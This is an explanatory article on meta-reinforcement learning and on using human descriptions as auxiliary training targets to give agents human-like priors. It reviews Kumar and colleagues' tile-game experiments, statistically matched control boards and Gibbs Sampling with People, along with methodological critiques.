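# Training agents with natural-language descriptions to instill human-like priors

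## Inductive biases, meta-reinforcement learning and descriptions as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The reward measures how well the agent did but carries little information about which lesson to take to the next problem. Some researchers have therefore also trained agents to predict a description of the problem, written in ordinary language or as a short computer program, hoping that the agents will then generalise more like people. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, tested this on a game of uncovering red tiles on small grids. Agents that learned to predict people's descriptions of the grids got better at patterns people find easy and worse at patterns people find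 hard.

### Inductive bias and prior

Suppose a player uncovers the first three tiles in the top row of a four-by-four grid, and all three are red. Each of the 13 covered tiles may be red or white, so $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ complete patterns fit what the player has seen. One is a plain horizontal line, and nearly all the rest are irregular scatters of red. Most people would bet on the line, and so expect the fourth tile to be red, although the three tiles fit the other 8,191 patterns equally well.

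An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data equally well. The idea goes back at least to Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, which Gordon and Desjardins quote: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples.

A prior is an inductive bias in the form of probabilities, one for each hypothesis, fixed before any data come in. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data:

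$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis (a complete pattern) and $d$ is the data (the uncovered tiles). In the grid example, $P(d \mid h)$ is 1 for every pattern with those three tiles red and 0 for every other, so the data only rule out patterns, and the prior determines the relative probabilities of those that remain.

A learner whose prior treats all 65,536 possible patterns as equally probable still gives the fourth tile in the top row a probability of one half of being red after the other three turn out red. It would do the same after fifteen red tiles, because its prior treats the tiles' colors as independent. A second learner's prior puts half its probability on the eight full rows and columns, 1/16 on each, and spreads the other half evenly over all the patterns. This learner will act quite differently after the same three tiles. The top row keeps its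 1/16, and the evenly spread half also shrinks to 1/16, since only one pattern in eight has those three tiles red. These two possibilities are now equally probable, so the fourth tile is red with probability 3/4, against 1/4 for any tile outside the top row.

Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, cite the general result that no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. A learner therefore has to make assumptions about the problems it will meet, and a machine's assumptions may differ from people's. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, give an example from a grid containing a chain of red tiles. Once people recognized the chain, they followed it without error, while trained agents kept trying tiles to the side. Over the whole experiment, people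 did better on patterns built from simple rules, and agents did better on patterns with matching statistics but no underlying rules.

### Two loops of learning

Engineers can build an inductive bias into a machine, or the machine can acquire one by learning, as Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) note in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, are the standard example of a built-in bias, and they can learn to classify images from less data than plainer networks need. But learning can reduce the effect of a network's design. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) reports on 430 models of four common designs, each with starting weights learned from earlier tasks. Those weights shrank the differences between the designs, and in some cases removed them.

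Meta-reinforcement learning is a way of acquiring the bias. It trains one agent by reward on many related tasks, so that the agent adapts quickly to a new one. The tasks come from a task distribution, a collection of tasks with a probability for each. In the tile game a task is a board: one grid with a fixed hidden pattern of red tiles. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective, for the kind of agent that matters here, as

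$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\Big].$$

The agent's weights $\theta$ should maximize the average reward over tasks $M$ drawn from the distribution $p(M)$ and over the sequences of moves $\tau$ that the agent makes in each task. The factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The agent is usually a recurrent network, which works through a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. The tile-game agents use a common type, the LSTM (long short-term memory). Training changes the network's weights slowly over many tasks, while the internal state lets the agent adapt quickly within a single task.

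The outer loop is ordinary reinforcement learning. The training program samples a board, clears the LSTM's internal state and lets the agent play. It then adjusts the weights in the direction that would have earned more reward. It repeats this over many boards, and the weights come to encode regularities that the boards share.

The inner loop runs within a single board and does not change the weights. At each step the LSTM receives the current view of the grid, its last move and the reward for that move, and updates its internal state. The state after three red tiles in a row differs from the state after two reds and a white, so the next move can differ too.

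An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports calling this second process learning. They trained an LSTM on two-armed bandits, games with two levers that give rewards with unknown probabilities. Each episode had a new pair of levers and 100 pulls. After 20,000 episodes, they froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new pairs. It lost less reward to bad pulls than two standard bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. (These results average the best five of 100 training configurations.) When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance. So the network was learning about the new levers from the rewards it had just received, even though its weights were fixed.

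Binz and colleagues show how a network can learn a prior from its training tasks. In their example, a biologist has measured three insects of a new species at 16, 12 and 15 cm. If the mean lengths of species are normally distributed around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm, Bayes' rule predicts about 13.8 cm for the next insect, slightly below the sample average of 14.3 cm. Binz and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the next length over many simulated species, and its predictions came close to the exact Bayesian ones. The network had learned the prior from the distribution of training species, without anyone building it in.

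A researcher who can write down the desired prior can try to instill it through the choice of tasks. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) does this for linguistic priors by sampling many artificial languages from a Bayesian model and training a network to learn each one quickly. This is harder for human priors in general, because nobody has a formula for most of them. The right tasks also do not guarantee the right bias, since several strategies may earn a good reward on the same tasks. Kumar and colleagues concluded in 2020 that their agents, trained on boards built from rules, had picked up statistical by-products of the rules. The difference between learning the rules and learning their by-products can go unnoticed as long as the test boards resemble the training boards. Beck and colleagues warn that recurrent agents of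 this kind may generalise poorly beyond their task distribution.

### Auxiliary losses

Descriptions offer another route, which leaves the tasks as they are and adds to what the agent must do with them. A loss is a number that training drives down. An auxiliary loss is an extra error term that makes the network predict something besides its next action:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{reward}} + c \, L_{\text{prediction}}.$$

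The first term is small when the agent earns a lot of reward, and the second is small when its prediction is accurate. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the second term, so with $c = 0$ the agent trains on reward alone.

Why should a prediction that earns no reward alter the agent's moves? The reason is that the two jobs share machinery. An encoder, the first part of the network, turns the raw grid into a list of numbers, the features. One branch of the network uses the features to choose a move and another uses them to make the prediction. Write $\phi$ for the encoder's weights. The training signal that reaches them is

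$$\nabla_\phi L_{\text{total}} = \nabla_\phi L_{\text{reward}} + c\,\nabla_\phi L_{\text{prediction}},$$

so errors in the prediction reshape the encoder, and the branch that chooses moves has to work with whatever the encoder supplies. If an accurate prediction depends on whether the red tiles form a line, training pushes the encoder to represent lines, and the agent can then use that feature in play. It is under no obligation to.

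*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016) is an early example of the arrangement. It describes an agent called UNREAL, whose extra tasks run through the same convolutional network and LSTM that it acts with. There is also some evidence that predicting information helps an agent more than receiving it as input. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts a 2016 comparison between an agent that received a depth map, a picture of how far away everything is, as an additional input and one that had to predict depth. The agent that predicted depth did significantly better.

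*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that no theory guarantees that an auxiliary loss will help the main task, that researchers find it hard to say what makes a good prediction target, and that the weight $c$ needs tuning. (The survey's term is "auxiliary task"; it uses "auxiliary loss" for a broader class.) In its example of a failure, an agent that must reconstruct its whole observation may fill its features with background noise, since the loss rewards reconstructing the noise as much as anything else. The target determines which details the features keep, and human descriptions are one way to choose those details.

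### Three uses of language

Language can enter a learning system in quite different places. The most familiar is the instruction: the agent reads a sentence such as "open the red door" and acts on it. A recent example, from July 2026, is a method called LA-MAML, which Singla, Natarajan and Diddigi (2026), in *From Trajectories to Instructions*, built on an older method, MAML. In MAML the inner loop does change the weights. The agent tries out the new task, and the algorithm takes a small corrective step on the basis of that experience. LA-MAML skips the trial and computes the correction from the instruction:

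$$\theta' = \theta + \delta f_\phi(\text{instruction}).$$

A pretrained language model turns the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. A second network, which unlike the language model is adjusted during training, converts the embedding into a shift of the agent's weights. $\delta$ sets the size of the shift.

Singla and colleagues tested LA-MAML on unseen tasks in seven environments of BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, doors and objects. In one door-opening environment, LA-MAML needed 204 steps on average, compared with 561 for MAML. In the simplest environment, they needed 43.6 and 44.2 steps, a difference within the variation between runs. When the researchers left out the language-based shift at test time, the door-opening agent went from 194 steps to 451, so it relies on the sentence when it acts. All the instructions came from templates, so the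 results provide little evidence of how the method would handle loose or incomplete wording.

A description can also serve purely as a training target. The agent learns to predict the description's embedding but never receives the description as input, and at test time it sees only the tiles. Any effect of the descriptions on its behaviour must then come from the trained weights, so this setup is well suited to testing whether language can instill a prior. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) makes a similar distinction between language-conditional learning, where the problem itself requires language, and language-assisted learning, where language only helps. *Select-to-Act* (2026) still uses this division. The 2019 survey also found that most of the work used synthetic language, generated from simple grammars and templates. Template text is easy to produce,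 but any human expectations it contains are those of the person who wrote the template.

Finally, a model can use sentences as its hypotheses. It lists candidate descriptions of the hidden pattern ("the top row", "a square in the corner"), gives each a prior probability, discards those that the uncovered tiles contradict, and chooses its next move by weighing the rest. The model uses language while it reasons, and a researcher can inspect its prior directly. When descriptions are instead a training target, the researcher has to infer the prior from how the agent plays.

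### Why people's words might carry their priors

People have short names for patterns they find natural. "The top row" takes three words, while describing seven irregularly scattered tiles may require a list of positions. Someone who describes a board therefore unintentionally shows which features seemed worth mentioning. Kumar and colleagues call such descriptions a repository of human priors, and note that their participants wrote of lines, shapes and letters. Two boards that people describe with the same word should get similar embeddings, so training an agent to predict those embeddings should encourage it to treat the boards as alike. The idea is plausible, but it assumes that the language model producing the embeddings preserves the distinctions people were making.

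Human-like inductive biases are attractive for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because they could make agents easier to predict. People who have watched an agent in several situations rely on their own inductive biases to guess what it will do in a new one. Their guess is more likely to be right if the agent shares those biases. If the agent earned the same scores in a different way, the guess may fail in the cases nobody thought to test. Kumar and colleagues suggested in 2022 that human-like biases would make systems easier to interpret and work with, but they measured how well agents played and did not ask people to predict the agents' moves. An agent could also share people's priors, such as expecting lines where they do, and still pursue a goal its users never wanted.

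Human priors also bring human errors. Binz and colleagues describe a network with a single hidden unit that learned to solve probability problems and reproduced two well-known human mistakes. It revised its estimates too little when given new evidence, and it neglected base rates (how common something was to begin with). These errors arose because the network was so small, and no human descriptions were involved, so the result does not show that descriptions pass errors on. It does show that a system can be more human-like without being more accurate. Likewise, on the tile-game boards that people find hard, agents trained on people's descriptions uncovered more wrong tiles than agents trained on reward alone.

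## A tile-revealing game on which people and trained agents differ

The tile game starts from a grid of covered tiles with one red tile showing. On each move the player uncovers a tile, and the board ends when all its red tiles are showing. Players who finish a board differ only in how many other tiles they uncovered, and fewer is better. Kumar and colleagues used seven-by-seven grids of red and blue tiles in 2020, and four-by-four grids of red and white tiles in their 2022 study of descriptions.

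Agents learn the game from points. In the 2020 version a red tile earns 1 point, a blue tile costs 1, the last red tile earns 10, and choosing a tile that is already showing costs 2. (In 2022 Kumar and colleagues lowered the reward for the last red tile to 5.) Take a horizontal line of five red tiles with the middle one showing. A player tries the tile above it, which is blue, and then works outwards along the line without another mistake. The rewards are −1, 1, 1, 1 and 10, which add up to 12, against 13 for a perfect player. The mistake costs an agent more than that one point, because it delays the later rewards, and the 2020 agents trained with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9. Seen from the start of the board, perfect play is worth

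$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 \times 10 = 10,$$

and the same play after one wasted move is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$.

People saw their points on the screen, but the points did not affect their pay. They still had a reason to play carefully, because they had to find every red tile before moving to the next board, and wasted clicks kept them in the experiment longer.

### Scoring a player against a simple heuristic

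Some boards are harder than others, so a raw count of blue tiles can mislead. Kumar and colleagues compare each player with a simple program, the nearest-neighbour heuristic, which uncovers random tiles next to the red ones already showing. They run it 1,000 times on every board and record the mean number of blue tiles it uncovers, $\mu$, and the standard deviation, $\sigma$. A player who uncovers $b$ blue tiles on that board gets the score

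$$z = \frac{b - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the heuristic uncovers 4 blue tiles on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A player who uncovers 2 scores $(2 - 4)/2 = -1$, one standard deviation better than the heuristic. A player who uncovers 7 scores $+1.5$. On a harder board, where the heuristic averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3, uncovering 7 would score $-1$.

A score of zero is a modest standard because the heuristic uses only the fact that red tiles tend to touch. A player can beat it without knowing the rule behind a board, for instance by noticing that red tiles often run in straight lines. The score is also sensitive to $\sigma$. If the heuristic's results vary so little on a board that $\sigma$ is 0.5, uncovering two fewer blue tiles than the heuristic's average gives −4. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues mostly compared raw counts and used the z-score for one analysis, but it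 is the main measure in their later studies.

### Chains, trees and loops

The 2020 boards came from a grammar, a small set of rules that build a pattern step by step from a starting red tile. A chain grows by one tile at each end, always along the same line. A tree adds two tiles at right angles to each other and then branches again from one of them, without ever forming a red two-by-two square. A loop starts as a red two-by-two square and grows by adding more of these squares. After each step, the pattern stops growing with probability one half, and it always stops if it runs out of room.

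The player sees the starting tile first, so knowing the rules helps. If a board is a chain and the tile to the right of the starting tile is red, the tile to the left of the starting tile must be red too.

To test whether players use such rules, Kumar and colleagues needed control boards that were statistically similar but did not come from the grammar. (They called these "null" boards in 2020 and "metamers" later.) They trained a small neural network to predict the color of one randomly masked tile on a structured board from the other 48 tiles. It reached about 99% accuracy on its training boards.

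They then used the network to make the control boards by Gibbs sampling, which redraws one part of an object at a time, given all the other parts. Each board began as a grid of random colors. They masked one tile, had the network compute the probability that it was red, and made it red with that probability. They did this for all 49 tiles and repeated the sweep 20 times, for a total of 980 recolorings per board.

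The network was very accurate, but it did not simply reproduce chains, trees and loops. A grid of random colors is unlike anything in its training set, so the network had to fill in tiles in situations that the grammar never produces, where its predictions depend on its own inductive bias. The resulting boards did not differ significantly from the structured ones on three measures: the balance of red and blue tiles, how often neighbouring tiles had the same color, and how often three adjoining tiles did. These measures are simple, so two sets of boards can agree on all three and still differ in ways that matter to a player.

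Fifty people took part, 25 on structured boards and 25 on control boards. Each played 24 boards, with no practice beforehand. Kumar and colleagues trained separate agents on each kind of board, for a million episodes each. They kept the boards that people played out of the training and used them to test the agents.

People did better on the structured boards, while agents did better on the control boards (p < 0.0001 for both differences). People played fairly well from the first board. They improved on both kinds over the 24 boards, but more on the structured ones.

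A few control boards happened to be patterns the grammar could have produced. People did better on these than on the other control boards, but agents did not, as one would expect if only people were using something like the grammar's rules.

The timing of mistakes within a board supports the same conclusion. A player who works out the rule partway through should choose red tiles more often from then on. On structured boards, people chose red more often in the second half than in the first, while agents chose it less often. On control boards, agents improved in the second half and people did not.

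### A better agent with the same weakness

These first agents also played worse than people on both kinds of board, and they did not beat even the nearest-neighbour heuristic. One likely reason is that their first layers connected every tile to every unit, so the design did not distinguish neighbouring tiles from distant ones, whereas people can see at a glance which tiles touch.

Kumar and colleagues therefore replaced the first layer with a convolutional one, which processes small neighbourhoods of tiles. This network had fewer adjustable weights than the old one, so they could attribute any improvement to the bias built into the design. The new agent beat the heuristic. It also beat people on the control boards, but people still beat it on the structured boards.

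Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation because each group does better than the other on one of the two tasks. It rules out the explanation that agents are just worse at the game, since they would then do worse on both tasks. Changing one layer of the network made the agent a much better player, but it still did better on control boards than on structured ones.

### Eight rules and four kinds of network

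The earlier experiment used only three patterns from one grammar, a narrow basis for a claim about people and machines. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) repeated it with eight rules, each with its own control boards. Four of the rules (copy, symmetry, rectangle and connected) were inspired by *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book, which used such patterns to show the limits of very simple networks. The researchers recruited 800 people, 50 for each of the 16 sets of boards. The first agent they tested was an LSTM with a convolutional layer.

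The table gives the results for each rule, based on statistical tests in an earlier preprint of the same title by Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022). "Rule" means the players did significantly better on boards built from the rule, and "control" means they did better on the control boards.

| Rule | Red pattern | People | LSTM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | A random three-by-three pattern that appears twice | Rule | Control |
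| Symmetry | A shape mirrored across a row or column | No clear difference | Control |
| Connected | A closed ring | Rule | Control |
| Pyramid | A stepped triangle, sometimes on its side | Rule | Control |
| Tree | The branching pattern from 2020 | Rule | No clear difference |
| Zigzag | A staircase of straight segments | Rule | No clear difference |
| Rectangle | A rectangle | Rule | Rule |
| Cross | Two crossing lines, upright or diagonal | Rule | Rule |

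Averaged over the eight rules, people did better on the rule boards (t = −13.8) and agents on the control boards (t = −4.9). The interaction is the most direct measure of a difference between them, because it tests whether moving from control boards to rule boards changes people's scores and agents' scores by the same amount. The changes clearly differed (F = 888.7, where a value near 1 would be expected if there were no interaction), and the size of this effect varied a great deal from rule to rule (F = 339.6). A table in the preprint gives slightly different F values, 903.0 and 335.4, which lead to the same conclusion.

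The results varied considerably between rules, which the averages don't show. The agent did better on control boards for only half of the rules. It found rectangles and crosses easier than their controls, and the cross rule helped it more than it helped people. Symmetry gave people no measurable advantage. Kumar and colleagues suggest that symmetry may be hard to recognise in this game because the player sees the shape only one tile at a time.

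People's advantage over the agent on rule boards is also less clear than the article's summary suggests. According to the text, people did significantly better for every rule except cross. The preprint's table of tests supports this for only five of the eight rules. It shows no significant difference for symmetry or cross, and the agent did significantly better than people for trees. On the control boards, the agent was ahead for every rule but cross in both the text and the table. Based on the table, the full double dissociation of 2020, with people ahead on one kind of board and the agent on the other, therefore holds for five rules.

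The agent's very large test statistics, such as a t of about 165 for crosses, also need careful interpretation. The degrees of freedom imply 15 agent results for each set of boards, and the methods section describes training one selected model per set. If the 15 results are repeated runs of that one model, they would vary very little. The tests would then show that the model's scores are stable, but not that a newly trained network would score the same.

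Could another kind of network do better? The researchers tried three, all with some claim to handle abstract structure:

- An Episodic Planning Network, which adds to the LSTM a memory of its recent moves.
- A transformer, the design behind modern language models, which treats the 49 tiles as a sequence and learns which ones to relate to each other.
- CoRelNet, which works from a table of how similar each tile is to every other.

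They trained these for eight million episodes, compared with two million for the LSTM. All three did better on control boards on average (t = −5.1, −8.9 and −3.5) and showed the interaction with people (F = 1,176, 2,389 and 713). The plain LSTM usually played better than any of them.

Each network had its own exceptions. In the preprint's tables, all three newer networks did better on closed rings than on their controls, although the LSTM did worse. The transformer also did better with trees, the Episodic Planning Network with pyramids, and CoRelNet with symmetry. So some neural networks can learn these rules, but which ones a network learns seems to depend on its design. People learned more of them than any network did.

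### Choices on half-finished boards

Because a score for a whole board doesn't show how the player reached it, Kumar and colleagues also looked at single moves. They took four rules on which the agent did much worse than on the controls, stopped a board partway, and compared the agent's next move with the moves of ten people per rule. Those people had already played 25 boards built from the same rule.

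On the copy board, where one of the two patterns was already visible, everyone clicked near the place where the second had to be, and half of them chose a tile that the rule guaranteed to be red. The agent clicked elsewhere. On the pyramid board, most people filled in the base, but the agent chose a tile below it, where every tile was blue. On the board with an unfinished ring, all ten people chose a tile that would close the ring, while the agent chose one that would not necessarily close it.

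The symmetry board is the most interesting of the four because people's overall scores had shown no benefit from symmetry. Still, most people clicked a tile that had to be red if the shape was symmetric, and the rest chose tiles that could still have been red. The agent tended to click a tile that couldn't be red if the shape was symmetric. People can evidently use symmetry once enough of the shape is showing, even if that is too late to improve their overall score.

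This comparison is small and selective. The researchers called it exploratory and chose rules they already knew the agent had trouble with. It does show what the difference in scores can look like in play. The agent's errors were confident moves that broke the rule.

### Why success on new boards is not enough

The agents in 2020 did reasonably well on structured boards that they had not seen in training. They may have needed only the local statistics that the rules produce, which are the same in new chains as in old ones. One player could recognise a chain and extend it at both ends, while another could have no idea of a chain but have learned how often a tile is red given the tiles around it. Shown three red tiles in a row, both would try the next tile along, and they might get nearly the same score on every new chain.

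Control boards keep many of the local statistics but drop the rule, so a player who relies on the rule should do worse on them, while a player who relies on local statistics should not. In the main comparisons of 2020 and 2023, however, the agents that played control boards had also trained on them. Their good scores show that these networks learn such boards easily, but don't directly show what an agent learns from structured boards.

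Kumar and colleagues closed much of this gap with a further test. They trained a single agent on rule-based boards from all eight rules, with no control boards, and tested it on both kinds. For seven of the eight rules, it did at least as well on the control boards as on new rule-based boards. This is hard to explain if the agent was relying mainly on the rules. In 2022 Kumar and colleagues found the same reversal in an agent trained only on boards made by people.

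Part of the result may have another explanation. The control boards were made by a neural network, and the 2023 article acknowledges that this network may have left statistical patterns in them that suit the agents, which are also neural networks. The boards were also imperfectly matched, as the pyramid and symmetry controls differed from the originals in how often neighbouring tiles agreed. Neither point explains why people did worse on the control boards, but both make it harder to tell how much of the agents' advantage there comes from a general preference for statistics over rules.

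People had a lifetime's experience of rectangles and crosses, while the agents had only the game. The researchers had also chosen the rules themselves, assuming that people would find them natural, but the scores did not support that assumption for symmetry. In 2022 they dropped the hand-written rules and took their boards from patterns that people had produced.

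## Test boards sampled from people's own expectations

In an early version of the 2022 study, *Using Natural Language to Guide Meta-Learning Agents towards Human-like Inductive Biases*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues set out to sample the new boards directly from people's prior. The 65,536 possible patterns are too many for anyone to rate, and asking people for drawings would only bring out a few favourites. The researchers therefore used Gibbs Sampling with People (GSP), a procedure in which successive people each fill in one missing part of a stimulus. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for stimuli such as colors, chords and faces. One participant might move a slider to adjust the hue of a color until it looked as much like lavender as possible, and then another would adjust its lightness. Each tile on a board has only two possible colors,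 so the version for boards replaces the slider with two buttons.

### One answer at a time

At each step a participant sees a board with 15 colored tiles and one grey one, and chooses red or white for the grey tile. The computer fills in the answer, greys out a different tile and shows the board to someone else. After 16 answers every tile has been greyed out once, which completes one sweep.

Suppose three tiles in the top row are red, the fourth is grey and the other twelve are white. The complete board must have either a full top row or the same row without its fourth tile. If a participant, like the learner that expected lines, puts 1/16 on each full row and column and spreads the other half evenly over all 65,536 patterns, the full row has a probability of 1/16 + 1/131,072 and the incomplete row 1/131,072. The odds that the grey tile is red are therefore 8,193 to 1. The participant only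 has to judge which board is more plausible, not estimate the probability of either.

A two-tile board shows how such small judgements add up to a whole prior. Suppose everyone's prior is 40% for two reds, 40% for two whites and 10% for each mixed board. Someone who sees one red tile should then think the grey tile has a 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80% chance of being red. Suppose also that the chain starts with the first tile red and the second white, and that in each sweep people refill the first tile and then the second. The chance of two reds is 16% after one sweep, 31% after two and 37% after three, and it continues towards 40% as the effect of the starting board fades.

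The same thing happens with 16 tiles. Write $x_k$ for the grey tile and $x_{-k}$ for all the others. If the boards already follow the prior $p(x)$, greying out a tile and refilling it according to the prior changes nothing, because

$$p(x_{-k})\,p(x_k \mid x_{-k}) = p(x).$$

So once the chain has reached the prior, it stays there. It reaches the prior from any starting board if both colors always have some chance of being chosen, because it can then move from any board to any other.

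### What people have to do for this to work

The argument requires people to answer in proportion to their beliefs. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024), which runs the same procedure with GPT-4 as the participant, gives the assumption as

$$P(\text{choose } i) = p(x_k = i \mid x_{-k}, c),$$

where $c$ is whatever the question asks for, such as the color of lavender. Someone who thinks a tile is red with probability 80% should answer "red" 80% of the time. This is a strange thing to expect, because a person who wants to be right as often as possible would answer "red" every time.

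Harrison and colleagues relax the assumption. In their model people do choose the option that seems best to them, but how good an option seems varies randomly from one judgement to the next and from person to person. If this noise has a particular, commonly assumed shape, and a person gives the two colors probabilities $r$ and $w$, then

$$P(\text{red}) = \frac{r^\beta}{r^\beta + w^\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is larger when there is less noise. With $\beta = 1$ people answer in proportion to their beliefs. With $\beta = 2$ the person who is 80% sure of red answers "red" 94% of the time, and the chain settles on a sharpened version of the prior, in which a board that is twice as probable as another turns up four times as often.

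Sharpening doesn't change which boards are the most probable. Kumar and colleagues only used the most frequent ones, so this departure from the assumption probably did little harm. But the chain needs some randomness in people's choices. If everyone always chose the likelier color, the chain would get stuck on the first board that no single change could make more probable.

The method also requires people to share the same prior, or nearly the same one. Harrison and colleagues treat individual differences as part of the noise, which is reasonable if the differences are small and unsystematic. But if half the participants expect lines and the other half expect checkerboards, a board that passes back and forth between them may end up as a compromise that neither group would have expected. Harrison and colleagues also warn that the results may not hold for other groups, such as participants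 from another country.

Passing each chain between people also has the advantage that nobody's answer depends on having seen the previous steps. Harrison and colleagues checked how much this matters in an experiment on emotional speech. Chains with one person throughout gave much the same results as chains with a new person at each step.

### From 24,000 answers to 500 boards

Kumar and colleagues recruited 272 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and screened them for color blindness. They ran 100 chains, each starting from a random board and lasting 15 sweeps. At each step, a participant said what color the hidden tile should be if "a very simple rule" had produced the board. Each sweep covered the 16 tiles in random order, so the chains produced 100 × 15 × 16 = 24,000 answers, or about 88 per person.

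Lines, squares and other connected shapes emerged, though nobody had asked for them. The researchers estimated each board's probability from how often it appeared during sampling. They kept the 500 most frequent boards, called the GSP boards, which make up less than 1% of all possible patterns.

Fifteen sweeps may be too few for these frequencies to match the prior. Under the prior with the full rows and columns, a chain that had reached the full top row would leave it only about once in 8,194 answers, or 512 sweeps, so the final board of a 15-sweep chain would depend heavily on its starting board. Real participants are surely less certain, so their chains move more freely, and starting 100 chains from different random boards also helps. Still, a board may be frequent partly because random boards easily turn into it. The GSP boards are therefore better evidence of which patterns people favour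 than of how probable they think each pattern is.

### Control boards for the new set

Kumar and colleagues made the control boards by the same procedure as in 2020, but trained the network on GSP boards. The network had three layers of 16 units, and they report that it predicted masked tiles with over 99% accuracy. It then replaced the human participants as the sampler.

The 99% accuracy may be less impressive than it sounds. According to the early version of the study, the network had to reproduce the entire board, including the 15 tiles it could see. If the 99% counts all 16 tiles, a network that copied the visible ones and guessed the masked one at random would score 97%.

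The two sets should have similar statistics, and Kumar and colleagues give the number of red tiles as an example. GSP boards have 8.4 red tiles on average (standard deviation 2.26) and control boards have 7.4 (standard deviation 2.01). The difference is not significant (p = 0.12), meaning that if both sources produced the same average number of red tiles, a difference at least this large would turn up about 12% of the time.

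That does not show that the averages are equal. A small sample can easily miss a real difference, and this sample was probably small: Kumar and colleagues set aside 25 control boards for testing, and 25 boards per set would give roughly the reported p-value. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.26^2 + 2.01^2}{25}} \approx 0.60,$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.2 tiles. The data are compatible with no difference at all, and also with a difference of two tiles on a board of 16. With 500 boards in each set, the same averages would have given a p-value far below 0.0001. To show that the sets match, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how large a difference they could ignore, say half a tile, and then collect enough boards to rule out anything larger.

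A difference of one red tile probably matters little for the main result, because the z-score corrects for some of the difference in difficulty. Also, a set that was only harder would not shift people and agents in opposite directions.

### An agent trained only on people's boards

The first agent to play these boards was the baseline for the whole study. It had the same design as the convolutional LSTM agents in the earlier experiments. It trained for a million episodes on only GSP boards, learning from reward alone, without descriptions. Kumar and colleagues then tested it on control boards and on GSP boards held out of training.

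The agent did better on the control boards, and people did better on the GSP boards (p < 0.0001 for both). Each set had 50 human players, who played 24 boards each and had not helped make the boards.

This result is surprising for an agent trained only on boards made by people. Binz and colleagues explain that a network trained on many tasks should come close to the best possible predictions for its training distribution. The network has to be large enough, and training has to find the right weights, which no theorem guarantees. An agent close to this ideal would have learned the probabilities of the GSP boards, and with them much of the human prior. It could still score better on the control boards if they were easier, but people found them harder. Either the agent missed the regularities that help people, or the control boards have other regularities that help the agent more.

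Kumar and colleagues trained the agent 15 separate times, so the result does not depend on one lucky or unlucky network. The error bars show the variation between trained agents and between people, and the significance tests appear to be based on the same variation. If so, the tiny p-values mean that newly trained agents would probably perform similarly on these boards. They are weaker evidence about performance on a new set of control boards, since a few odd boards among the 25 could shift the average.

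The researchers summarise each agent's behaviour by its performance gap, which is its score on control boards minus its score on GSP boards. An agent that scores −0.2 on control boards and −0.5 on GSP boards has a gap of +0.3. Lower scores are better, so a positive gap means the agent does better on GSP boards. People have a positive gap, and the baseline agent has a negative one.

### Do the control boards suit neural networks?

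The new control boards, like the eight-rule ones, came from a neural network, so they may suit agents that are also neural networks. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the new boards combine the GSP data with the sampling network's "own inductive bias".

The baseline agent never trained on control boards, but it may fill gaps in the same way as the sampling network that generated them. Both networks learned from GSP boards and then had to handle unfamiliar grids. The sampling network started from random colors, and the agent worked from half-uncovered control boards. If they extrapolate alike, the agent's guesses will often be right, because the sampling network placed the red tiles. The shared bias would have to be common to quite different networks, since the sampling network, unlike the agent, has no convolutional layer and no memory.

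A second set of control boards, made without a neural network, would help settle this. For instance, a researcher could randomly sample boards that match the GSP boards in the number of red tiles and in how often each pair of tiles agrees. If the agent still did better on these control boards, the explanation that it relies on statistics would be much stronger.

The two sets also differ in how their boards were selected. The GSP boards are the 500 most frequent boards from the human chains, which excludes oddities that appeared only once or twice. Kumar and colleagues describe no such selection for the control boards, which may include many oddities. These could explain some of people's difficulty with the control boards, but not why the agent found them easier.

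### Does the instruction create the preference for simple patterns?

The participants who made the boards had to assume a very simple rule. A chain of people settles on beliefs about whatever the question asks for, so with this question it samples from

$$p(x \mid \text{simple rule}) \propto p(\text{simple rule} \mid x)\, p(x).$$

The last factor is the general prior, which is how probable people think a board is when they know nothing about where it came from. The other factor is how likely they think a board with this pattern is to have come from a simple rule. Someone could believe that most grids are irregular and still complete every line to fit the question. Kumar and colleagues describe the boards as samples from people's prior expectations about grids, which is a stronger claim than the instruction supports.

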